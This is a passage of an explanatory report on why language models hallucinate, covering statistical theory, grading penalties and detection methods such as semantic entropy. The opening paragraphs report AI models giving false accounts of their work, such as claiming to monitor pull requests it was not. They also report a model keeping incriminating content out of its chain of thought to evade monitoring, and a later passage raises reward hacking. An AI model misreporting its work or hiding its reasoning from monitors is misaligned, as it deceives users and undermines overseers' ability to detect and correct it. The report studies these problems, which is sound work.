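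Opus 4.7 did slightly better, at 89.5%, according to *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026). When the request referred to something missing, such as an attachment the user had forgotten, Opus 4.7 scored 91.8% and Mythos Preview 93.8%. This large improvement within a few months suggests that developers can greatly reduce such inventions. Opus 4.7 still invented something in about one in ten of the requests that needed a missing tool, but the prompts are designed to tempt the model, so ordinary use should produce fewer failures.

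False reports of work also still occur in long tasks. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* lists failures from that model's system card. In one, Claude claimed to be monitoring pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, when it was not. In another, it fabricated a check of which model had produced a transcript. Users often delegate this sort of work so that they don't have to watch it, and they may discover a false report much later than the person who asked for a prime.

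OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure covers all kinds of misaligned behaviour, so it can't show whether false reports fell by the same proportion. OpenAI later added a warning to the card that observing no failures in one setting does not establish that the model is reliable in others.

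The card also reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The strongest evidence against o3-mini and o1-preview came from such information. If a newer model gives a false assurance and its reasoning contains no admission, it will be harder to tell a lie from a mistake. Mowshowitz had warned in 2025 against punishing models for what they write in their reasoning, because they might learn to hide their intentions and deceive users anyway. OpenAI's finding does not show that this happened with Astra, and most of the evidence for the finding comes from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring.

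Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Fortune that the card does not always properly describe how OpenAI ran its evaluations (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026).

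## An unknown birthday and the statistical theory of hallucination

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave a wrong title and a wrong year (2002, 2005 and 2007), and two named the wrong university. Kalai finished his dissertation at Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

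Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning, so wrong birthdays need a different explanation from GPT-4's false factorisations. Kalai and colleagues trace them to both stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict existing text, which leads it to write plausible dates without evidence. Post-training could teach it to decline to answer, but most tests that developers use to compare models favour guessing.

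### Judging a text and writing one

The theory starts with the task of judging whether a given text is valid or an error, which seems easier than writing. Kalai and colleagues call this task Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the source of the training data. The other half are errors, with every plausible error equally likely to be drawn. A language model can do this task without modification because it assigns a probability to every text. The text is classified as valid if its probability is above a threshold, and as an error otherwise.

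Let V be the set of plausible valid texts, E the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| their sizes. The threshold is 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues proved that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error, and err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items it misjudges. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that does.

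The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of misjudging a text. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, while the error's probability in the test is 1/(2|E|). The model therefore writes the error at least twice as often as the error appears in the test. If the model rejects valid texts, it gives too little probability to texts that are common in the training data. But when δ is small, the texts to which the model gives a probability of at most 1/|E| must make up about the same share of its output as of the training data. The valid texts among them can make up at most |V|/|E| of the output, and errors make up the rest of that share.

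For example, suppose a model has never seen certain people's birthdays and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. For each person, one date is right and 364 are wrong. "I don't know" also counts as valid, so |V| = 2 and |E| = 364. Each date's probability, 1/365, is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. This is correct for the wrong dates, which make up half the test, but it misclassifies the right date, which makes up the other half if the training data always state the date. So err_iiv is 0.5. No response has a probability above the threshold, so δ is 0, and the inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

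### Why a calibrated model errs, and how it can avoid erring

Calibration here compares how often a model writes certain things with how often they occur in the training distribution. It doesn't concern the probabilities the model states in its text.

Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that pretraining makes δ small. Pretraining minimises a loss that is high when the model gives low probability to the real text. Suppose we multiply every probability above the threshold by the same factor, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The rate at which the loss changes as the factor moves away from 1 is exactly δ. If δ were not zero, an adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, so a well-trained model should already include it.

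They also reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after. This is only indirect evidence. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out about the same charts, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, that the exam involves choosing among four letters, whereas the theory covers free generation.

A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. In the birthday example, it puts all its probability on a reply that never appears in the training data, so δ is 1 and the lower limit on errors falls below zero. The inequality therefore forces hallucination only in a calibrated model that is asked about facts it could not have learned. Post-training can make "I don't know" more common in a model's replies than in its training text, but this makes the model less calibrated in this sense.

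### Facts that appear only once

To estimate how many facts a model can't know, Kalai and Vempala used an idea of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953. Their example of such a fact is that a woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Such sentences are often true when people write them but almost always false when a program makes them up, and no rule separates the true ones from the false.

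Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the data. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern someone new. If users ask about people in those proportions, the model has never seen the answer to about 20% of the questions. It gives a date anyway, because the text it imitates gives dates, and it is right one time in 365. Its overall error rate should therefore be about 20%.

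A model may well memorise a single obituary, so the people mentioned once in its training data are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. Their share matters because it indicates how many others are missing from that data.

The exact theorem includes corrections for chance. Let sr, the singleton rate, be the share of training statements whose question appears only once with an answer, and let N be the number of statements. With a probability of at least 99%,

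err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For 100 million statements, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the first theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 18%. A matching theorem shows that some calibrated model would err at most 20.1% of the time. For only 1,000 statements, the third term is larger than 1, so the first theorem guarantees no minimum error rate.

Kalai and Vempala proved the earlier version of this result, for a model that writes without a prompt and never abstains. The later paper added questions and "I don't know". Both versions make the simplifying assumptions that the training data contain no falsehoods and that each fact can be written in only one way. The later version also assumes that the right answer is random and independent of everything else. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when either of the first two assumptions fails. *Innovation*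 (2026), which builds on the earlier framework, notes how narrowly that framework defines truth. A fact is whatever belongs to the source of the documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating when it writes anything absent from Wikipedia. The later version can also count texts as valid when the source never produces them.

The theory has more trouble with references to books and articles. Publications usually appear many times, on personal pages, in catalogues and in other papers, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet models are notorious for inventing them, and Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who had to pay $5,000 after submitting legal research with invented cases. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, explains that a neural network stores titles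 less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but it means that a low singleton rate does not predict few hallucinations, because the theory gives only a lower bound on how often models hallucinate.

### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Under the usual grading, a right answer scores 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess scores p on average, so guessing can never score worse than abstaining.

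Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards. Nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the research, concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues propose an indirect link, in which developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by the benchmark scores they produce. Training may also encourage hallucination more directly. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, says in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that reinforcement learning rewards right answers in the same way as benchmarks do, and Transluce suspected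 the same of o3's training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers during post-training often prefer a fluent, assured answer to a hedged one.

None of this measures how much of the problem comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but that their analysis can't separate the two. The paper's design compares questions about real but obscure works with questions that have no answer. The model can retrieve hardly anything in either case, but the honest response differs.

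The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepts the comparison with exams so fully that he wants to drop the word "hallucination". In Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, he recalls guessing on multiple-choice tests at school but never writing "John Smith" for a name he didn't know, although doing so would have earned him perhaps one extra point over the years. He was too embarrassed, and a model has no comparable restraint. His claim that training never punishes a wrong guess fits right-or-wrong grading, but not pretraining, where the loss rises if a model puts too much probability on the wrong word.

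### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI compared two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA's factual questions. The first three rows of the table are OpenAI's published figures. The last two rows include a penalty for each wrong answer.

| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |
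| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than the GPT-5 model, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. When it answers, it is right 24% of the time, compared with 46% for the GPT-5 model. If a right answer earns one point, any penalty above about 0.04 points per error would reverse the ranking. OpenAI did not intend accuracy to be SimpleQA's only measure. *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as many right answers with few wrong ones, and grades unattempted questions separately.

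The comparison shows that a model can rank higher on accuracy even though it misleads its users more often. It does not show why o4-mini guessed, because the two models differ in many ways besides how often they guess. When Kalai and colleagues included the scoring rules in the question, the GPT-5 model became the more accurate of the two, which suggests that it had missed some right answers by abstaining.

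### A penalty that matches a stated threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to tell the model how sure it has to be, and to set the penalty accordingly. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)L

points from answering. This is above 0 when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make the break-even point equal a chosen threshold t, one sets L/(1 + L) = t and solves for L, which gives

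L = t / (1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% likely to be right then averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right averages −0.2, so only the first should answer. The 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, which must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 puts the break-even point at two thirds. The 2026 version gives 3. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.9. At t = 0 there is no penalty, as in ordinary grading.

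Penalising wrong answers is an old practice, used in several school examinations. Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the penalty, an approach they call an open rubric. They want established benchmarks to adopt this approach because a separate hallucination test has little influence while the main leaderboards reward guessing. Some newer benchmarks do penalise errors.

They tried this on four leading models of 2025, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave under a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Each cell below gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

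| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models. With a penalty, the safeguard helps every time, whether or not the model knows the scoring, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive. Stating the penalty also raised all four models' scores even without the safeguard, most of all Grok 4's. Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard improves accuracy when the question tells the model to guess, but they used a different version there, which picks the better of two answers and never abstains.

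With penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero without the safeguard, even though the question stated the scoring rules. Each would have scored higher by declining every question. The models evidently estimated their chances of being right poorly.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely specify a threshold, so a model may do well under an open rubric and still misjudge how much certainty a user wants. A wrong capacity limit for a lift does more damage than an invented meaning for an acronym. A test that doesn't tell the model how much certainty each question requires would measure whether it can recognize this difference, which an open rubric cannot do.

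### Prime numbers are not birthdays

Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones such as 572 < 120523, which a model can get right by learning the underlying rule. They see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about systematic facts. Even if the sentence "9677 is prime" appears only once in the training data or not at all, the singleton bound doesn't apply to it, because the bound requires an answer that is independent of the rest of the data, and the primality of 9677 follows from arithmetic.

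For errors of this kind, Kalai and colleagues offer other causes, above all a model that suits the task badly. Their example is counting the D's in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave answers as high as 6 and 7. The right answer is 1. These models don't receive the word as letters but as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts reliably because it first spells the word out. (The reasoning they quote leaves out one of the E's, which makes no difference to the D's.)

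The trigram model, an older type of program, shows the effect in isolation. It predicts each word from only the previous two. If one sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" and another is the same but with "He", the model's input is "out of" in both cases. It has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time. Similarly, a model that classified numbers as prime or composite using only their last digit and whether their digit sum is divisible by 3 could not distinguish 1117, which is prime, from 1147, which is 31 × 37, however much text it was trained on. Both end in 7, and neither digit sum is divisible by 3.

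In its general form, this result gives

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · opt,

where C is the number of possible answers, exactly one of which is right, and opt is the lowest error rate on Is-It-Valid that any model of the given type can reach. For "prime" or "not prime", C is 2, and the formula reduces to err ≥ opt. This adds little. With only two answers, choosing the right one and recognising it are the same task, so the theorem amounts to the statement that a model that can't tell primes from composites will mislabel some. Finding out why a particular model can't tell them apart takes experiments like those on step-by-step working or on the model's internal activity.

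Computational hardness, another cause on their list, explains fewer false claims about numbers than one might expect. Their example is decrypting a message without the key. Factorising a very large number is hard in a similar way, since nobody knows a fast method for ordinary computers. Fast methods do exist for testing whether a number is prime, and neither task is hard for the numbers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which are all below 20,000. A model that claimed to have factorised a 600-digit number would be a better example of this cause than GPT-4's answer about 9677.

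The argument about grading carries over to primes more easily. About 72% of the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 are composite. A model with no other information that answers "not prime" earns 0.72 points on average under ordinary grading and about 0.45 with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 it loses about 0.1, so it should abstain. But a grader that checks only the verdict does not discourage invented factors, because "Not prime, because 13 × 745 = 9677" earns as much as "not prime". To penalise false support, the grader has to check the factors as well.

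### Claims that hallucination is inevitable

Several researchers have tried to prove that all language models must hallucinate. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define hallucination as any mismatch between a model and a "ground truth" function that gives the right output for every input. Both the model and the function must be computable, meaning that a program could produce their outputs. They prove that no model can learn all computable functions, and conclude that any model used as a general problem solver will hallucinate.

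Proofs of this type use a diagonal argument. They start with a numbered list of all possible models and a numbered list of questions, then define the truth so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) also mentions a more concrete proof from the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. No program can do this correctly for every program.

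The conclusion is much weaker than it sounds. The argument constructs a truth that each model on the list gets wrong for some input. That is no reason to think that any of them fails on a question someone would ask. Primality is one particular function, and a few lines of code compute it without error. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* objects that errors may be unavoidable somewhere among infinitely many inputs and still be too rare to matter.

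Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer what it covers, such as the chemical symbol for gold or 3 + 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never hallucinate. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the two groups define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a mismatch whenever the function has another value, so the program would fail on nearly every question by their definition. Kalai and colleagues, like most users, don't consider it a falsehood.

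*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the theorem to show that models cannot correct themselves completely and therefore need outside aids, such as document search. Outside aids may well be useful, but the theorem is a poor argument for them, because a model combined with a search program is still a computable system and the same proof applies to it.

Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. This is consistent with abstention as a way to avoid errors, since a model that abstains also gives up some of that range.

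How many right answers to give up in order to avoid wrong ones depends partly on what users need. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, objects that a model answering "I don't know" to everything would be of little use. Vempala told IBM that changing pretraining to treat "I don't know" more leniently might have undesirable side effects. Another option is to reward abstention in post-training. In the test on four models, with no scoring stated, the safeguard removed between 10 and 32 wrong answers per 100 questions, depending on the model, and between 3 and 13 right ones.

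## Asking the same question again to detect errors

Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard in which a model answers a question twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. This check needs no outside source. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, at least two had to be wrong, which anyone could tell without knowing the right one. Several methods of detecting hallucinations build on the same idea, but none works well on an error that the model repeats every time.

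### Contradictions that the reader never sees

In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) looked for contradictions in encyclopedic prose. They had four models describe 30 subjects from Wikipedia. For each sentence, a small program extracted a statement in three parts, such as "he", "was born" and "on August 15, 1955". The researchers gave the same model the preceding text and the first two parts, and asked for a new sentence that filled in the third. A second model, usually ChatGPT, then read both sentences, explained whether they contradicted each other, and then answered yes or no.

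The date in this example comes from ChatGPT's description of the computer scientist William T. Freeman. On the second try, it wrote that he was born in 1960. A contradiction proves that at least one statement is false, but both may be false. Freeman was born in 1957, so both sentences were wrong here, as in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions.

Mündler and colleagues had each model state the same fact a second time. The new sentence contradicted the original for 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences, 17.7% of ChatGPT's, 19.0% of Llama-2-70B-chat's and 22.9% of those from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. A reader would not have seen these contradictions, because the second sentence was never part of the description.

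Human annotators also labelled the pairs. ChatGPT found 83.2% of the contradictions in its own text, and 84.2% of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions. When Vicuna did the checking, it found only 25.1%.

To remove a contradiction, the second model rewrote the original sentence without the disputed detail, leaving only that Freeman was "born in the United States". The researchers repeated this three times and deleted any sentence that still conflicted. With ChatGPT as the second model, this removed between 76.3% and 89.5% of the contradictions, depending on which model had written the text. However, the procedure removes a disputed detail even if it is true and only the new sentence is false. The researchers report almost no loss of informative content, but they counted a sentence as informative if it triggered no contradiction. Their measure therefore would not reflect the loss of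 a correct date.

The annotators could not settle 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions using Wikipedia or a web search, so looking up the facts would not always have helped. But while ChatGPT needed an average of 259 tokens to write a description, detecting contradictions took 79 times as many, or about four cents per description at 2023 prices. Removing them took 90 times as many, or about five cents.

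*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) looked for errors in a text by comparing it with new versions from the same model. GPT-3 wrote 238 passages, mostly about people, and annotators found inaccuracies in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. GPT-3 then wrote each passage 20 more times at temperature 1. In the best of five comparison methods, a model was asked whether each new version supported a given sentence, and the sentence's score was the share of "No" answers. Averaged over all cutoffs for flagging a sentence, 93.4% of the sentences flagged by this score were inaccurate, compared with 73.0% for random flagging and 87.5% for the best score based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. Checking an eight-sentence passage this way takes 160 yes/no questions, in addition to the 20 new versions. With only four new versions, the correlation between the scores for whole passages and human ratings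 fell from 0.78 to 0.76.

### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. A detector that compared only the wording would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, even though they mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the method, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

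The first step is to ask the model the same question ten times at temperature 1, because at temperature 0 the answers would all be the same.

The second step is to group the answers by meaning. Another model, GPT-3.5 in the main tests, judges whether one answer entails the other, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. Two answers belong to the same group only if each entails the other. The model is also given the question, so it groups "Paris" with "The capital of France is Paris".

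The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups,

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

where p_k is the probability of group k. The main version of the method calculates p_k from the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers. A simpler version, which performs about as well, uses the share of the ten answers that fall into the group, so it also works on models that reveal only their text. H is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and ln 10, or about 2.30, if no two do. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural.

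### An example with 8633

The number 8633 is 89 × 97. Neither its last digit nor its digit sum, 20, shows that it is composite. Suppose we ask a model ten times whether 8633 is prime and why. In this invented example, it answers "prime" six times, "not prime, because it is 89 × 97" three times, and "not prime, because it is divisible by 7" once. (Dividing by 7 leaves remainder 2.) The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

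H = 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.90 nats.

This is well above 0, so the method would flag the question as risky. It would not identify the right answer, and a majority vote would choose "prime".

If the model answers "prime" all ten times, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if the model correctly answered "89 × 97" every time, so the test misses the error. A model that answers "prime" with probability 0.9 will also, by chance, give that answer all ten times in about 35% of such tests.

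The result also depends on how finely the judge distinguishes meanings. If the judge compares only the verdicts, the last two groups merge and the entropy falls to 0.67. If five answers are "not prime" and five are "89 × 97", the strict rule makes two groups, because the factorisation entails that 8633 is not prime but "not prime" does not entail the factorisation. The entropy is then 0.69, even though all ten answers are correct.

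Farquhar and colleagues report a failure of this kind. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes gave the year 1998 and sometimes the full date, 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different answers and wrongly predicted an error.

### What semantic entropy detects

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are arbitrary in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the software's chance choices. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Kim and colleagues would call this a semantic illusion. They reserve "confabulation" for nearly the opposite case, errors where the right answer never appears.

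Farquhar and colleagues do not count errors that a model makes consistently as confabulations, and they do not claim that their method detects them. These errors include misconceptions learned from false text, falsehoods that training rewarded, and systematic failures of reasoning.

The researchers tested six open models on 400 questions from each of five collections, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school-level mathematics problems. Entropy computed over answers grouped by meaning separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 without the grouping. Showing the model its own alternative answers and asking whether the main one was true reached 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity reached 0.687.

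An AUC of 0.790 means that in about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one has the higher entropy. Any cut-off would therefore reject some right answers and let some wrong ones through. The test counted errors of every kind, so the method may do better on arbitrary errors alone. The method outperformed the trained classifier, which can also detect other kinds of error. Farquhar and colleagues infer from this that arbitrary errors are a major part of all errors. This inference is weak because the classifier may detect every kind of error poorly.

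To test the method on longer texts, researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered every question three more times. The entropy of the answers, averaged over a claim's questions, predicted whether the claim was false better than asking GPT-4 directly whether it was likely to be true.

Each short question requires ten extra answers plus the comparisons. If all ten answers agree, the judge makes 18 checks, because it compares each new answer with the first one in both directions. If no two agree, it may make up to 90.

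### Contradictions over several turns

ChatGPT listed 5 and 8 as a pair of primes again after admitting to Stoughton that 8 is not prime. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, use reversals like this as a warning sign. After a model's first answer, they continue the conversation with prepared follow-up prompts until it has answered 20 times. At each turn, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity gives a score s between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be hallucinated. They then compute

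SpikeScore = max |s_{k+1} − 2s_k + s_{k−1}|,

which is the sharpest change of direction anywhere in the conversation. If three successive scores are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the value is |0.3 − 1.8 + 0.2| = 1.3. Scores that rise steadily from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4 give 0. A conversation in which every score is high also gives a low value, as long as the scores barely change.

In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, conversations that began with a hallucination had an average SpikeScore more than twice as high as those that began with a correct answer. Models also abandon correct answers under pressure, so a reversal alone is weak evidence that the first answer was wrong. The method relies on reversals being sharper after a wrong answer.

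Deng and colleagues show that a hallucinated answer scores higher than a correct one with a probability of at least 77.5% if the averages and spreads of the scores meet certain conditions. They checked these conditions on Llama-3.1-8B. For two of their four models, the measured average was only 74.7%, so the conditions probably do not hold in general.

### Comparing an answer with the model's own verdict on it

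Asking the model whether its first answer was right takes less computation than asking the original question again. In *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026) treat the model's verdict as another statement that may be false. If the verdict is that the answer was right, the answer and the verdict are either both right or both wrong. If the verdict is that the answer was wrong, exactly one of them is right.

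Suppose a model says that 8633 is prime, then rejects that answer. The answer is wrong and the verdict is right, but the reverse would be true if the model had rejected the correct answer, "89 × 97". The rule doesn't distinguish these cases, so Mi and colleagues' method, LaaB, combines it with the model's internal signals. They train one detector to predict from these signals whether the answer is true, and another to predict whether the verdict is true. Training penalises the pair when their predictions break the rule. Only the first detector runs after training, so using LaaB requires no extra questions.

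LaaB raised the average accuracy of a detector based on internal activity by only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points on four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose from 75.4% to 77.5%, compared with 73.3% for SelfCheckGPT with 15 new answers per question and 64.6% for the model's own verdict alone. On trivia, SelfCheckGPT did almost exactly as well as LaaB.

Mi and colleagues acknowledge that the rule cannot, in theory, correct a case in which both detectors are wrong. Limiting the model to "Yes" or "No" may also add noise when it would otherwise have answered "I don't know". Users of a commercial chatbot cannot apply the method themselves, because it requires access to the model's internal activity. The main form of SpikeScore has the same restriction.

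### Cheaper detectors and new subjects

Generating ten extra answers per question takes too much computation for many uses. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes linear probes that estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal activity during a single answer. The results suggest that some information about semantic entropy is present before the model writes its first token, much as Cox and colleagues could predict a yes or no before any reasoning. The probes also transferred to new kinds of questions better than probes trained directly to recognise correct answers.

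Deng and colleagues got a different result when they trained each detector on one of six collections of questions and tested it on the other five. The table gives the average AUC for each model. "Similar wording" measures only how alike the text of a model's answers is. ICR Probe is another recent detector that uses a model's internal activity.

| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
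|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.621 | 0.670 | 0.636 | 0.662 |
| Similar wording | 0.631 | 0.692 | 0.644 | 0.664 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.527 | 0.528 | 0.521 | 0.527 |
| Classifier trained on correctness | 0.569 | 0.576 | 0.571 | 0.579 |
| ICR Probe | 0.746 | 0.744 | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| SpikeScore | 0.747 | 0.786 | 0.747 | 0.787 |

The probes for semantic entropy did little better than chance, and worse than the classifier trained on correctness. Semantic entropy itself needs no training, but it scored well below the 0.790 of the earlier study and slightly below the measure based on wording. This shows that the method's score can vary between studies, not that the method has stopped working, because the models and most of the questions were different. SpikeScore scored highest, though on two models its lead over ICR Probe was less than 0.01. Deng and colleagues invented SpikeScore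 and ran the rival methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

SpikeScore also did well when the models answered from retrieved documents, with AUCs between 0.76 and 0.87. Semantic entropy scored between 0.60 and 0.68 on the same questions.

A detector's performance drops more on some new subjects than on others. Mi and colleagues trained LaaB on three collections and tested it on the fourth. On trivia, its F1 score (averaged over right and wrong answers) was 78.2, almost the same as the 78.7 it reached after training on trivia itself. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, it scored 59.3, compared with 71.8 after training on MMLU.

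Mathematics seems to be especially hard for detectors that look at only one answer. In *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) combined 15 indicators that can be computed from a single answer. Some came from the model's token probabilities, and others estimated how typical each token was of what a much larger model would write. On medical questions, a simple classifier using all 15 reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on right and wrong answers) of 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the model. For mathematics, the researchers trained it on one batch of Qwen3-8B's solutions and tested it on the next. It scored 0.52 when one model had labelled the solutions as right or wrong and 0.50 when another had, compared with 0.5 for chance.

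Ermilova and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the batches. By the second set of labels, 29% of the solutions were correct in the first batch and 72% in the next. More complex classifiers reached 0.78 and 0.57, but these are probably too optimistic because they are the best results from a search through many combinations of indicators. The researchers also found no correlation between the models' own assessments of their medical answers and whether the answers were right, which is another reason to be cautious about self-judgement.

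### When every answer agrees

Ten answers from one model are less independent as evidence than answers from ten people who each work out a sum separately, because the model's answers all come from the same training. The version of GPT-4 that called nearly every number composite would have had low entropy on the 500 primes while being wrong about almost all of them. The forum user's GPT-4 denied in every new chat that 3 divides 2457.

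Filtering by agreement can improve accuracy but still leave errors that the model repeats consistently. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly every time, gives the same wrong answer to 15 every time, and varies on the other 25. Rejecting the 25 leaves 75 answers, of which 15, or 20%, are wrong. Asking more times cannot reduce that share, because more samples only show more clearly which answer the model gives most often.

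Asking a different question may reveal errors that repeating the same one does not. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 about its invented factors in a new session, instead of asking again whether the number was prime. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending semantic entropy in a similar way, by rephrasing the question or changing the scenario, as in a cross-examination.

Invented factors might also reveal an error if they change from run to run. If a model called 9677 composite ten times and offered ten different factorisations, the entropy would be 0 for its verdicts but 2.30 for its factorisations. A detector for mathematical claims should therefore compare the reasons as well as the verdicts. It would still miss the error if the model gave 13 × 745 every time.

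## How often current models hallucinate on two benchmarks

Comparing a model's answer with an outside source can reveal an error that asking again would miss because the model makes it every time. Two benchmarks test recent models this way. HalluHard compares long answers with the sources they cite, and AA-Omniscience compares short answers with known correct ones. One model has a hallucination rate of 4% on AA-Omniscience, while another has 97% on HalluHard's research questions. Some of that gap reflects differences between the models, but much of it comes from the benchmarks' different questions and methods of calculating the rate.

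### Checking claims against the sources a model cites

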